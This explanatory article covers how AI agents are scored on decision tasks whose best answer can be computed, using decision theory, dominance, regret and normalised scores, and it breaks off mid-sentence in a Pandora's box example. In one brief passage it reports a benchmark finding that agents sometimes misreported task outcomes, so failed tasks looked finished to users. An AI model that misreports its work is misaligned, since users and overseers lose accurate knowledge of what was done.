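# Evaluating AI agents on decisions with a known best choice

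## What makes one choice the best

An AI agent is a software system, usually a language model with access to tools, that gathers information and takes actions over several steps for a user, who may be a person or an organisation. Agents compare products, choose suppliers and plan routes, all of which involve choosing between options. To test how well agents choose, researchers build artificial tasks in which a program can compute the best option in advance, then measure how much worse the agent's choice is. A set of such tasks with a common scoring rule is called a benchmark. This method needs an exact definition of "best", which researchers can take from decision theory, a field shared by economics, statistics and philosophy.

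### The parts of a decision problem

Much of the vocabulary comes from a theory of choice under uncertainty that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. *The Foundations of Statistics*, in its second edition (Savage, 1972), introduces the parts of the theory with the example of an omelet. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Each option has a definite outcome for each condition of the egg. For example, if the egg is rotten, breaking it into the bowl ruins the other five, while breaking it into the saucer protects them but leaves a saucer to wash.

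Savage called the options "acts" and the possible conditions of the egg "states of the world", and he defined an act as a function that assigns a consequence to every state. To choose between acts, the cook also needs information, meaning everything that bears on how likely the egg is to be rotten, and an objective, the rule that fixes how good each outcome is. A cook who trusts the grocer and hates washing up should use the bowl, but one who suspects the egg is rotten and cannot replace the other five should use the saucer.

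Once all four parts are in place, the best option is a matter of arithmetic. The expected value of an option *a* is the average of its values *V* over the states *s*, where each state counts in proportion to its probability given the information *I*:

$$EV(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid I)\, V(a,s)$$

The optimal choice, written *a\**, is the option with the highest expected value, or one of them if several tie. If the objective is a quantity to minimize, such as cost, the optimal choice is the option with the lowest expected value. This definition assumes that the choice does not change how likely each state of the world is.

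A ranking of outcomes is not enough for this calculation. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If staying dry with an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without an umbrella 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has an expected value of 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected value, 4.4 to 4. So if a user tells an agent only how the outcomes rank, the agent may not have enough information to identify the best choice.

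Savage, unlike a benchmark author, wanted rules with which "to police my own decisions for consistency". In his theory, both the probabilities and the values belong to the person who decides. Two reasonable people with the same evidence may assign different probabilities, and he saw no principle that would force them to agree. Benchmark authors remove this freedom by writing the probabilities and the objective into the task. This greatly simplifies the problem, and Savage conceded that he had no general rule for cutting a real problem down to a "small world" in which the calculation is possible.

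### Three packs of coffee

Suppose that an agent has to buy coffee, and that the shop sells the same coffee in three packs.

| Pack | Price | Weight | Price per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6.00 | 250 g | 2.4 cents |
| B | $9.00 | 500 g | 1.8 cents |
| C | $9.50 | 500 g | 1.9 cents |

The agent should buy B if the user wants the lowest price per gram, and A if the user wants to spend as little as possible today. Someone who sees only the receipt for A cannot tell whether the agent made a mistake.

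A receipt for C is another matter. C costs 50 cents more than B and contains nothing extra, so B dominates C. In general, a dominated option is no better than some other option in any respect and worse in at least one. If *x*ₖ measures how good an option is in respect *k*, then *b* dominates *c* when

$$x_k(b) \ge x_k(c) \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad x_k(b) > x_k(c) \text{ for at least one } k$$

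B ranks above C under any objective in which money matters and paying more or receiving less is never better. (If only weight mattered, they would tie.) An evaluator can therefore mark buying C as an error without knowing what the user wanted. This holds only if the comparison covers everything the user might care about. If C came in a resealable bag and the user cared about that, B would no longer dominate C.

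The example has so far left out uncertainty. Suppose now that the household needs 250 g this week, or 500 g if guests come, and that the objective is to spend as little as possible on coffee over the week. Leftover coffee counts for nothing. If the agent buys A and guests do come, someone has to go back for a second pack of A, which brings the bill to $12.00. With *p* for the probability of guests, the expected cost in dollars is

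$$\text{A: } 6(1-p) + 12p = 6 + 6p \qquad \text{B: } 9 \qquad \text{C: } 9.5$$

A is the best choice when *p* is below one half, and B when it is above. At a probability of 0.2, for example, A has an expected cost of $7.20. If the agent then opens the user's calendar and finds that guests have confirmed, *p* goes to 1 and B becomes the best choice, although the shop, the prices and the objective have not changed. The problem statement should therefore include what the agent could have found out. In the benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), an agent must question a person who holds some of the missing facts, and a solver computes how much each missing fact can change the best decision.

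C remains a mistake throughout, because B costs less whether or not guests come. This is dominance across states, the form in which Savage treats it:

$$V(b,s) \ge V(c,s) \text{ for every } s, \quad \text{and} \quad V(b,s) > V(c,s) \text{ for at least one possible } s$$

Savage connects dominance with what he calls the sure-thing principle. Suppose a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would. Then he should buy it without knowing who will win. Savage points out that people who assign quite different probabilities to events will still agree on which choices dominate others, provided they agree on which events are impossible. The evaluator who objects to C therefore does not need to know *p* either.

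The dominance argument holds only if the choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the states. For example, locking a bicycle can be the better choice because it makes theft less likely, even though leaving it unlocked saves effort whether or not the bicycle is stolen.

Benchmark designers use dominance. In *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), agents shop in simulated online marketplaces, and every task has exactly one product that both meets all the user's requirements and is the best on every preference the user states. That product dominates every other qualifying product on those preferences, so the researchers can score a purchase without deciding how much extra laptop weight an hour of battery life is worth. The scores therefore don't measure how agents handle real conflicts between goals, such as the one between A and B.

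When goals conflict, a pattern of choices may look like an error, but judging whether it is one requires an objective. In *RetailBench* (2026), a simulation in which agents run a shop, the agents chose the cheapest supplier of a product in 55.6% of cases and the supplier with the best quality in 21.5%. They could see prices directly, but quality showed only through returns and customer reviews. The cheapest supplier could be the right choice for a shop that wants to clear its stock by Friday. The simulation's objective is long-term profit, which low quality can reduce through returns and poor reviews, so the agents may have chosen the cheapest supplier too often. The percentages are still not error rates, because the cheapest supplier may sometimes have been the best choice for long-term profit too.

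### Measuring the loss

An evaluator usually wants to know how bad a choice was as well as whether it was wrong. Regret is the value of the optimal choice minus the value of the choice made:

$$R(a) = EV(a^{*}) - EV(a)$$

For costs, the subtraction is reversed, with the lowest cost subtracted from the chosen option's cost, so that regret is never negative. If the objective is the lowest price per gram, A has a regret of 0.6 cents per gram, B has zero and C has 0.1 cents per gram. If the objective is to spend the least today, A has zero regret, B has $3.00 and C has $3.50.

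For a user who cares about price per gram, choosing pack C is a much smaller mistake than choosing pack A, even though C is dominated and nothing in the shop dominates A. Dominance shows that a choice is a mistake but not how large the mistake is, so an evaluator who counted only dominated choices would miss the worse purchase.

In a run reported in *MemoryArena* (2026), GPT-5-mini searched for a gel moisturiser, opened the first result and bought it for $19.99. Two other models looked through more results and found a suitable one for $13.45. The regret would be $6.54 if the two products served the user equally well, but the cheaper one also fitted the request better, so the true loss was somewhat larger.

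The word "regret" has a second use that can cause confusion. Savage defined the loss of an act separately for each state, as the gap between that act and the best act for someone who knew for certain that the state obtained:

$$L(a,s) = \max_{a'} V(a',s) - V(a,s)$$

Savage noted that some people called this quantity regret, and he disliked the name, partly because it suggests that the person will eventually learn of the loss. In the household where guests have a probability of 0.2, A is the optimal choice and has zero regret in expected value. If guests do turn up, A costs $12.00 where B would have cost $9.00, so Savage's loss is $3.00 even though the decision was correct when the agent made it. An evaluator has to state whether regret is measured against the hindsight optimum or a fair oracle. The hindsight optimum is the best result for someone who knew everything in advance, and *Can LLM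 Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) describes it as standard in research on online pricing. A fair oracle has only the information the agent has.

Regret comes in the units of the task, and nobody can sensibly average cents per gram with minutes of travel. Many benchmarks therefore report a normalised score, which places the agent's result on a scale between two reference results:

$$N(a) = \frac{EV(a) - EV(a_{\text{ref}})}{EV(a^{*}) - EV(a_{\text{ref}})}$$

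A normalised score gives the optimal choice 1 and the reference choice, often produced by a simple rule, 0. *AlgoWorlds* (Xu, Wang and Meng, 2026), a benchmark of routing, dispatch and similar planning problems, uses a score of this kind, with a deliberately suboptimal decision as the reference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding a constant to all values, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes which option has the highest expected value. Neither operation changes the normalised score, so it is the same whether values are in dollars or cents.

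The scores depend heavily on the choice of reference. Suppose the objective is price per gram and the simple rule is "buy the pack with the lowest price tag". The rule picks A, so A is the reference and scores 0, while C scores (2.4 − 1.9) / (2.4 − 1.8), or about 0.83. If the author takes C as the reference instead, with the same packs and prices, C scores 0 and A scores −5. A score of 0.83 also doesn't show how much money is at stake, which is 50 cents in this shop and might be far more for a company that dispatches a thousand trucks.

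### A completed purchase and a good one

Many tests of agents check only whether the agent finished the job, such as whether it placed an order that met the conditions. All three packs of coffee would pass such a check. Li and colleagues formally distinguish task completion, which is whether the agent brings about some outcome, from decision quality, which is the share of attempts in which that outcome is one of the best available under the user's objective.

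In an ordinary version of the researchers' marketplaces, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts. The researchers then added tactics that real shops use to steer customers, such as sponsored placement and fees revealed late, without changing the products or their true prices. The share fell to 17.3%. In the hardest setting, with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90% of attempts without steering and in none of 50 attempts with it. In all 50, the model stopped on the first page and bought a valid but inferior product, so a test that checked only whether the purchase was valid would have counted every attempt as a success.

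Xu and colleagues found a similar gap in planning problems where nobody was trying to steer the agent. They distinguish a feasible decision, which breaks none of the task's rules, from an optimal one. The leading models reached feasible decisions in most cases, but the best of the seven, Claude Opus 4.8, found the optimum in only 38.61%. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol collected all the information it needed to plan a journey by public transport, but chose a route with a total cost 63.3% above the optimum. The route had a shorter travel time than the optimal one but much higher costs for changing lines. If only exact optima count, this route scores the same as one that costs a cent more than the optimum, which is a good reason to report regret or a normalised score as well.

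In *Agentic Commerce World*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market where buyer and merchant agents trade. They count a permitted but commercially poor choice as a valid result and score it accordingly. They discard a run only when the evaluation system itself fails or cannot verify what happened. Of 861 runs that fell short of full marks, 99 left the market in the same state as a run with full marks on the same task, so an evaluator who looked only at the final state would have missed the errors in those 99. Some of them may come from tasks that ask for a report and no transaction, where the market's records stay the same whatever the agent answers.

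User satisfaction does not reliably show whether an agent made the best choice. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users with different personal profiles rated what agents delivered, and their ratings diverged from task completion. Some users were dissatisfied with tasks the agent had completed in full, while some failed tasks looked finished to them, partly because the agent had misreported the outcome. Satisfaction also depends on which options the user sees. The buyer of the $19.99 moisturiser might have been content with it without scrolling down to the one at $13.45.

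## Building tasks whose best answer can be computed

A benchmark's author has to know the value of the optimal choice to calculate regret or a normalised score. The author can plant an option that dominates the others, have a program check every option, run an exact algorithm that finds the best option without checking them all, or derive the answer from an economic model. The method affects how large the task can be, whether it can include conflicts between goals, and how the answer might be wrong.

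### Four ways to find the optimum

Planting a dominating option, as *CAVEAT* does in its simulated marketplaces, takes the least computation. In a catalogue of 2,112 products, a program can confirm that the planted product is the best by comparing it with each of the others. But such a task leaves out conflicts between goals.

Enumeration, computing the value of every option and choosing the highest, can deal with such conflicts because the objective fixes how much each factor counts. It works well for three packs of coffee but becomes impractical when one decision consists of many smaller ones. If a dispatcher has to assign 14 jobs to 5 vehicles, and any job can go in any vehicle, there are 5¹⁴, or about 6.1 billion, possible assignments, and with 20 jobs there are about 95 trillion.

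Exact algorithms avoid most of this work. Suppose a dispatcher has two vans that can each carry two jobs, and pays a fixed cost for each van in use plus a cost for each job.

| | Fixed cost | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van 1 | $10 | $2 | $6 |
| Van 2 | $10 | $4 | $5 |

Assigning each job to its cheapest van puts job 1 in van 1 and job 2 in van 2, for a total of $27. Putting both jobs in van 1 costs $18 because the dispatcher pays for only one van, so choosing the cheapest van for each job separately does not produce the cheapest plan.

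Dynamic programming, a standard family of exact algorithms, takes the jobs one at a time and records only what can still affect later costs, which in this example is how full each van is. There are two ways to put one job in each van, costing $27 and $30. Both leave the same room for later jobs, so the program keeps the $27 plan and discards the other. This saves almost no work with two jobs. But with 14 jobs and 5 vehicles that can each carry a load of up to 4, there are at most 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations of loads to record after each job, compared with 6.1 billion assignments. The result is still exact because the program discards a plan only when it has another that costs no more and leaves the same room in every vehicle.

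An economic model can give the answer through a formula. Suppose that a shop sells 100 − 10*p* packs of coffee a day at a price of *p* dollars, and that each pack costs the shop $2. The daily profit is

$$\pi(p) = (p-2)(100-10p)$$

The shop earns the most, $160 a day, at a price of $6. The task's author knows this because they wrote the rule for demand. An agent that sees only prices and sales has to work out the rule from experience. If it settles on $5, it earns $150 a day, or 94% of the optimum.

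### How AlgoWorlds builds a task

*AlgoWorlds*, the benchmark of planning problems from the previous section, shows how much work a reliable answer takes. Its ten types of problem, which Xu and colleagues call families, include assigning jobs to vehicles, choosing sites for stations and arranging machines in a row. In every family, the parts of the decision affect one another through shared limits or costs, as the two jobs in the vans do.

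The first step is to write a generator, a program that produces the data for one problem, such as the loads, capacities and prices. Xu and colleagues wrote one for each family of problems. Each generator takes settings for the problem's size and structure, and the same settings always produce the same problem, so other researchers can reproduce the benchmark. The data, called an instance, stay hidden from the agent.

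An exact algorithm written for that family then solves the instance. For vehicle dispatch it works like the procedure described above. If *D*ᵢ(ℓ) is the lowest cost of assigning the first *i* jobs so that the vehicles carry the loads ℓ, then putting the next job in vehicle *v* gives a candidate cost of

$$D_i(\ell) + r_{v,i+1} + f_v \cdot \mathbb{1}[\ell_v = 0]$$

where *r* is the cost of doing the job with that vehicle and *f* is the vehicle's fixed cost. The last term adds the fixed cost only if the vehicle was empty until then. For each new combination of loads, the program keeps the cheapest candidate.

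The researchers also count the elementary steps the algorithm takes and use the count to sort instances into four levels of difficulty. Level 1 covers roughly 33,000 to 131,000 steps, and level 4 roughly 17 to 67 million. This puts different kinds of problems on a common scale, since a problem with 14 jobs may not be as hard as one with 14 machines. However, the scale measures the algorithm's work, which may not match how hard an instance is for a language model.

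An exact algorithm guarantees the right answer only if its implementation is correct. Xu and colleagues therefore solve every instance with a second, independently written program that works through the problem in a different direction or uses a different formulation. They keep an instance only if both programs return the same decision and value, and both find that no other decision is equally good.

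The station problem shows what the second program can catch. The task allows the agent to choose the second of two site options in at most *H* zones. The first program saves time by assuming that the best plan always uses exactly *H*. That is true of the instances the generator produces, but the rules don't require it. The second program keeps the limit of "at most *H*", so if the assumption failed for some instance, the two programs would give different answers and the researchers would discard that instance.

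Requiring a unique optimum excludes problems with several equally good answers, which the researchers acknowledge can occur in practice. It may also make exact scores harsher than they look. In the dispatch example that Xu and colleagues publish, with 14 jobs and 5 vehicles, one job cost is 6,103,515,625, or 5¹⁴, and one fixed cost is exactly 20 times that. The generator seems to have multiplied small costs of 1 and 20 by the number of possible assignments, perhaps to leave room for tiny additions that break ties. If so, some decisions scored as misses cost practically the same as the optimum.

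### Information at a price

The agent receives a written question and tools that return parts of the hidden data. Each call uses part of the agent's fixed budget, which is 97 units in the published dispatch example.

| Tool | What it returns | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet policy | Capacities and lists of vehicles and jobs | 2 |
| Job | One job's load and permitted vehicles | 1 |
| Vehicle contract | One vehicle's fixed cost | 4 |
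| Route row | Cost records for one vehicle | 3 |
| Dispatch window | Loads, permitted vehicles and cost records for two or three consecutive jobs | 14 |
| Trial evaluation | Whether one complete plan is allowed, and its cost | 5 |

An agent that reads the fleet policy, every job, every contract and every route row uses 51 units. Reading the jobs through five dispatch windows instead, along with the policy and the contracts, uses 92, and the one trial evaluation allowed would bring the total to 97. The budget therefore allows even this wasteful approach. For every task, Xu and colleagues checked that some set of calls within the budget is enough to reconstruct the instance and its optimum, and that calling every tool exhaustively would exceed the budget.

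This check affects how to interpret the score, because an agent that couldn't get the facts it needed might miss the best choice through bad luck. Here the agent could always have found those facts, and the researchers can see from the record of its calls whether it did.

Every instance comes in two versions that present the same facts differently. In the direct version, a single record gives the cost of doing a job with a particular vehicle. In the mediated version, one record links the vehicle to a shift, and another links the shift to the job and its cost, so the agent has to combine the two. Both versions have the same question, prices and budget, so any difference in scores between them comes from the presentation.

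The benchmark has ten families, each with four levels and three instances per level, for 120 instances in total. Each instance has two versions, which makes 240 environments. The researchers ran each of seven models three times on every environment, or 720 runs per model.

### Where the agents missed the optimum

GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact optimum in 38.19% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38.61%. Opus's results varied by several percentage points between trials, so the difference is not evidence that either model is better.

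Missing information explains only a small part of the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol collected enough information to determine the optimum in 647 of its 720 runs (89.86%), but it failed to choose the optimum in 58.42% of those 647. Most of these failures were plans that met all the rules but cost too much or earned too little. In about six other runs, the model reached the optimum without collecting all the facts the researchers counted as necessary. It may have been lucky, or, as Xu and colleagues allow, it may have reached the answer by a route their count does not include.

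How the facts were presented made little difference. All seven models did better with the direct version, by 0.6 to 6.4 percentage points, but the difference was statistically distinguishable from zero only for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. In at least 315 of the 360 matched pairs of runs, each model either found the optimum in both versions or missed it in both.

The two leading models found the exact optimum far more often on some types of problem than on others. The table gives the percentage of runs in which they did.

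| Family | What the agent decides | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket Assembly | Which tickets cover every item exactly once | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Station Siting | Which site to use in each zone | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Fleet Dispatch | Which vehicle does each job | 94.4 | 87.5 |
| Authorization Planning | Which sequence of packages to use | 72.2 | 62.5 |
| Migration Portfolio | Which package to use for each group of components | 6.9 | 22.2 |
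| Sequential Matching | How to pair participants in a fixed order | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Transit Routing | Which leg to take at each stage | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Machine Layout | Which slot each machine occupies | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Series Portfolio | Which of two lots to take for each title | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Evidence-Joined Routing | Which path to take through a network | 0.0 | 2.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 91% on the first four families and about 3% on the other six, so its overall score of 38.19% is not typical of either group. With eight families like the first four and two like the rest, the same model would have scored above 70%. The overall score on a benchmark like this depends heavily on the mix of problems, so it doesn't estimate the chance that an agent makes the best decision in general.

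It is not obvious why some families are so much harder than others. The models did far better on Basket Assembly than on Transit Routing, even though the exact algorithm for Transit Routing scales well and the time for Basket Assembly grows exponentially with problem size. Transit Routing and Authorization Planning both require certain numbers along the chosen sequence to add up to a target in modular arithmetic, where counting restarts from zero at a fixed number, as on a clock. Both also include costs that depend on consecutive choices. Neither feature is enough to explain the failures, because GPT-5.6 Sol found the optimum in 1.4% of runs in one family and 72.2% in the other.

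Difficulty level had a clear but smaller effect. Between level 1 and level 4, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of exact optima fell from 42.2% to 36.7%, while its average normalised score fell much further, from 0.88 to 0.62. Larger instances apparently increased the size of its mistakes more than their frequency.

Models that find the optimum about equally often can also differ in their overall performance. GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 24.86% and 26.39% of runs, but their average normalised scores were 0.35 and 0.54. Terra broke the rules less often, and its valid but suboptimal plans were closer to the optimum. Normalised scores also limit how much tie-breaking could matter. GPT-5.6 Sol's valid but suboptimal plans averaged about 0.62. A near-tie would score almost 1, so at most about three-fifths of those plans can have been near-ties, and the true share may be much lower.

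### Optima from economic models

In *AlgoWorlds* the agent can look up every fact it needs, but in *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) it has to learn how its environment works by trying things. The three *EconEvals* benchmarks are based on procurement, scheduling and pricing, which are standard problems in economics. The agent acts repeatedly and sees the results, so it can improve its choices.

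In procurement, the agent decides which goods to buy with a limited budget. The author of such a task knows how much each combination of goods is worth, and can compute the best affordable one. Fish and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, to find the optimum. A score then follows directly, as the share of the best possible value that the agent achieved:

$$S = \frac{V(a)}{V(a^{*})}$$

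The same formula works for pricing, with profit as the value. In the coffee shop, a price of $5 would score 0.94. Demand can also change while the agent is learning. If the shop's daily sales rose to 120 − 10*p*, the best price would move from $6 to $7, and an agent that stayed at $6 would earn $240 instead of the maximum $250.

Scheduling has a different kind of optimum, a stable schedule. The agent matches workers to tasks, where workers prefer some tasks to others and each task suits some workers better than others. Suppose Ana has the morning shift and Ben has the evening shift, but Ana would rather work evenings and her skills fit the evening shift better than Ben's do. Economists call Ana and the evening shift a blocking pair, because she prefers that shift to her own and suits it better than the person who has it. A schedule is stable if it has no blocking pairs.

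David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable matching always exists when each side can rank the other. The author of such a task therefore knows that the lowest possible number of blocking pairs is zero, even before finding the schedule that achieves it. If *B*(*a*) is the number of blocking pairs in the agent's schedule and *B*(ref) the number in a reference schedule, such as a random one, the normalised score becomes

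$$N = 1 - \frac{B(a)}{B(\text{ref})}$$

The same performance can look good as a share of the optimum and poor as a normalised score. At a price of $4, the coffee shop earns $120, or 75% of the maximum, although $4 is a poor price. If a simple rule also earned $120, the normalised score would be 0. High percentages in procurement or pricing are therefore hard to interpret without a simple rule's result on the same tasks.

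Fish and colleagues also propose "litmus tests" for choices with no objectively right answer, such as those between efficiency and equality.

### When agents reach the top of the scale

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In the February 2026 version of *EconEvals*, the best procurement scores were already nearly perfect. Four of the seven models in *AlgoWorlds* found the optimum in every run of Basket Assembly, so that task family no longer separates those four, although *AlgoWorlds* as a whole is far from saturated.

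With generated tasks, an author can change the settings to produce larger problems and compute their answers, without writing new questions by hand. Fish and colleagues made the difficulty of their tasks adjustable for this reason. New instances of the same size can also help detect memorisation. If a model has memorised answers to old instances in its training data, its score should fall when the numbers change.

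A new set of instances makes it harder to compare scores over time, because the new set may be easier or harder by chance. The author can reduce this problem by generating many instances at the same settings or by rerunning older models on the new set. A new set also doesn't help if a model has learned a trick that works for everything the generator produces. The shortcut in the first station program is such a trick, since an agent that always used exactly *H* sites would be right every time without checking whether fewer would do.

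The author can make the problems larger and harder only while it is still possible to compute a certified optimum. For Machine Layout, each extra machine slightly more than doubles the time the exact algorithm needs. For Basket Assembly, adding one item to each of the three groups can multiply the solving time by about eight.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ORAgentBench*, use a method that does not need one. Their benchmark has 107 tasks from operations research, the field that uses mathematics to plan things like freight routes, work shifts and production. Each task has a reference solution that the researchers have verified, and in many cases also a bound, which is a value that no solution can beat. The optimum lies somewhere between the two. With *g* for how much the agent's solution improves on the reference, negative if it is worse, and *W* for the distance from the reference to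 the bound, the score is

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}\!\left(1 + \frac{g}{W},\; 0,\; 2\right)$$

where "clip" cuts off values below 0 and above 2. Matching the reference gives 0.5 and reaching the bound gives 1. An agent passes if its solution obeys all the rules and scores above 0.4. Suppose that the reference plan costs $1,000 and no plan can cost less than $950. A plan that costs $1,005 then scores 0.45 and passes, one that costs $1,010 scores exactly 0.4 and fails, and one at $1,050 scores 0. Nobody needs to know whether the true optimum is $950 or $980.

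### If the agent can run a solver

The agents in *AlgoWorlds* could not run code. At the highest level, the exact algorithm takes at least 17 million steps, too many to work through by hand, so an analyst with the same facts would write a short program or use an existing solver. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a code environment or a solver might improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol had sufficient information in about 90% of its runs, so it could in principle have raised its score from 38% to around 90% by passing the facts correctly to a solver. The results don't show how much of that gain it would have achieved.

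This makes it doubtful that the 38% measures judgement in the ordinary sense. The two leading models understood the rules well enough to produce valid plans in more than 96% of runs, and they usually looked up the facts they needed. They mostly failed at a large search, which computers do well but neither people nor language models do well unaided. The result is still a fair warning for users whose agents have to plan deliveries without a solver, but it is much less informative for users whose agents can run code.

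The results in *ORAgentBench* suggest that such tasks can be hard even when agents use code. The agents have to write and run a program that produces the plan, and the best of fourteen combinations of model and software passed only 35.51% of all tasks and 20.59% of the hard ones. The tasks resemble real business problems more closely, in that the agent receives a written brief and several data files and has to work out the rules and how the files fit together.

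Both benchmarks include results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It produced valid plans in 83.89% of runs without code in *AlgoWorlds*, but its feasibility score with code in *ORAgentBench* was 0.55 even on the easy tasks. The two sets of problems differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show what code contributes, but it does show that being able to run a program does not guarantee a valid plan.

According to Li, Cai and colleagues, most failures came from weaknesses in strategy. The agents overlooked operational rules, set up the problem in ways that broke easily, had trouble constructing any valid plan, or stopped before improving a valid plan enough. Written guidance on operations research methods helped agents produce more valid plans on hard tasks, but it did not reliably improve the quality of the plans or the pass rate. The models tested include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are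 older than the leading models in *AlgoWorlds*, so newer models may do better.

A task can still measure judgement when the agent has a solver, as long as the agent has to decide what to solve. In the coffee shop example, a calculator prevents errors in dividing price by weight, but it doesn't help an agent that computes the lowest price per gram for a user who wanted to spend as little as possible today. If the task already gives the objective and all the numbers in a form that a solver accepts, it tests little beyond whether the agent uses the solver.

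*EconEvals* is a case in between. At the start, the agent does not know how its environment works, so it cannot give a solver the complete problem. A program could help it estimate demand from past sales, but the agent would still have to choose which prices to try.

Running the same instances with and without a code environment would separate search from judgement more directly. If an agent finds the optimum only with code, it understood the problem but lacked the means to search. An agent that has all the facts and still fails both times probably set the problem up wrongly.

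### If the answer key is wrong

All the scores in this section assume that the stored optimum is correct. If it is wrong in 5% of tasks, an agent that always chooses the best option can score at most 95% on exact matches. This would hardly affect a comparison between agents at 38% and 16%, but it would matter a great deal for agents near the top of the scale. An author might mistake the faulty tasks that those agents fail for the hardest ones, and an agent that reproduced the author's error would rank above one that had the right answer.

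The damage from an error also depends on the scoring formula. *AlgoWorlds* measures the gap between the agent's plan and the optimum as an absolute value, which ignores whether the agent's plan was better or worse. This makes no difference if the stored optimum is correct, since no plan can beat it. But if a faulty program had recorded the $27 plan as the best one for the two vans, an agent that found the $18 plan would have a gap of $9 and would count as having failed. In *ORAgentBench*, an error in the reference does less damage because a plan that beats the reference earns a higher score than the reference. Its scoring depends instead on the bound and on the program that checks the rules.

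The second solver in *AlgoWorlds* protects against programming errors unless both solvers contain the same one. It offers less protection when the written question differs from the formal problem. If the text left out a rule, both solvers would return the same optimum, but for a problem the agent had never received. The questions in each family share one template, so an unclear sentence could affect all 24 environments in the family, or a tenth of the benchmark.

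Very low scores by every model would be one sign of such a fault. Five families in *AlgoWorlds* have no model above 10%, but there is no evidence that their questions are faulty. In each family, at least one model found the exact optimum at least once, which would be unlikely if the text described a different problem throughout. In the Transit Routing example from the previous section, the agent's route also cost far more than the best one. Still, an author who finds a family with scores near zero should read some of the failures before concluding that the problems are hard.

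Li, Cai and colleagues check for this kind of mismatch while building each task. An agent attempts the task using only the public information, and a program checks its solution. If the check fails, the researchers work out whether the fault lies in the solution, the instructions, the data, the checking program or the design of the task, and correct it before trying again. Human reviewers then compare the public instructions with the hidden rules, and look for leaked answers and shortcuts. This process takes far more labour per task than running a second solver, which may be one reason the benchmark has only 107 tasks. It can find errors that two solvers would miss, but reviewers can overlook errors too. A task that an agent has solved may also still have a reference solution that is far from the best.

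## Choices about how much to find out

In *AlgoWorlds*, each lookup uses up part of a budget, but the agent gains nothing by leaving any of it unspent. Outside such benchmarks, searching usually takes the user's time or money, including fees for running the model. An agent can then stop before it has found a good option, or spend more on the search than a better option is worth. If a task states how much time or money searching takes and what the agent can expect to find, a program can compute when it is best to stop.

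The household that needs more coffee if guests come shows how to put a value on a piece of information. With a 0.2 probability of guests, the best choice is pack A, at an expected cost of $7.20. If the agent checks the calendar first, it buys B for $9.00 when guests are coming and A for $6.00 when they are not, so the expected cost is

$$0.2 \times 9 + 0.8 \times 6 = 6.60$$

The check is therefore worth 60 cents, and the agent should skip it if it costs more. The check would be worth nothing if no calendar entry could change the purchase.

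*Paying to Know* (2026), a proposal for markets where shopping agents buy verified product information, gives a rule for many choices about how much to find out. The agent estimates the value of each available fact, buys the most cost-effective one, and stops when the next fact is worth less than its price. An agent following this rule can stop too early when facts are useful only in combination. For example, a pack's weight doesn't help the agent find the lowest price per gram unless it also knows the pack's price, so an agent that values each fact separately may buy neither.

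### Pandora's box

In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman solved a more general search problem, known as Pandora's box. An agent faces several closed boxes and knows each one's possible prizes, their probabilities and the cost of opening it. The agent opens boxes one at a time, stops whenever it likes, and can keep only the best prize from the boxes it has opened.

Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value *z*, which solves

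$$E[\max(X - z,\, 0)] = c$$

where *X* is the prize and *c* is the cost of opening the box. The left side is the average improvement the box offers to someone who already holds a prize worth *z*. For that person, opening the box and stopping are equally good. The best policy is to open the boxes in order of reservation value, starting with the highest, and to stop once the best prize so far is worth at least as much as the reservation value of every closed box.

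Suppose that box A holds 10 or 0 with equal chance, box B holds 6 for certain, and each costs 1 to open. The reservation values are

$$\text{A: } \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - z) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; z = 8 \qquad \text{B: } 6 - z = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; z = 5$$

The agent should therefore open A first. If it finds 10, it stops, and if A is empty, it opens B.

| Policy | Average result after costs |
|---|---|
| Open A, then B only if A is empty | ½ × 9 + ½ × 4 = 6.5 |
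| Open B, then A | ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6 |
| Open B, then stop | 6 − 1 = 5 |

An agent that first opens the box with the higher average prize will choose B, which averages 6 against A's 5. The agent should open A first, because a prize of 10 ends the search, and if A is empty it can still open B. In the table, opening the boxes in the wrong order has a regret of 0.5, and stopping after B adds another 1.

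The best policy depends on the cost of opening a box. If the cost is more than 4 but no more than 6, the agent should open only B. If it is more than 6, the agent should open nothing. An agent that searches the same way at every cost will therefore be wrong at some of them.

### Telling the agent the odds

In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (February 2026), Ding, Tomlin and Durrett tested whether an agent can make this trade-off. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and a variant of the Pandora's box problem with three boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box or end the game by committing to one. Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so checking reduces the reward more when γ is low.

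Suppose the three boxes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If γ is 0.5, the agent should commit to the first box at once for an expected reward of 0.6, because after even one check it could earn at most 0.5. If γ is 0.9, it should check the first box and, if that is empty, the second. It then always knows where the prize is, and its expected reward is

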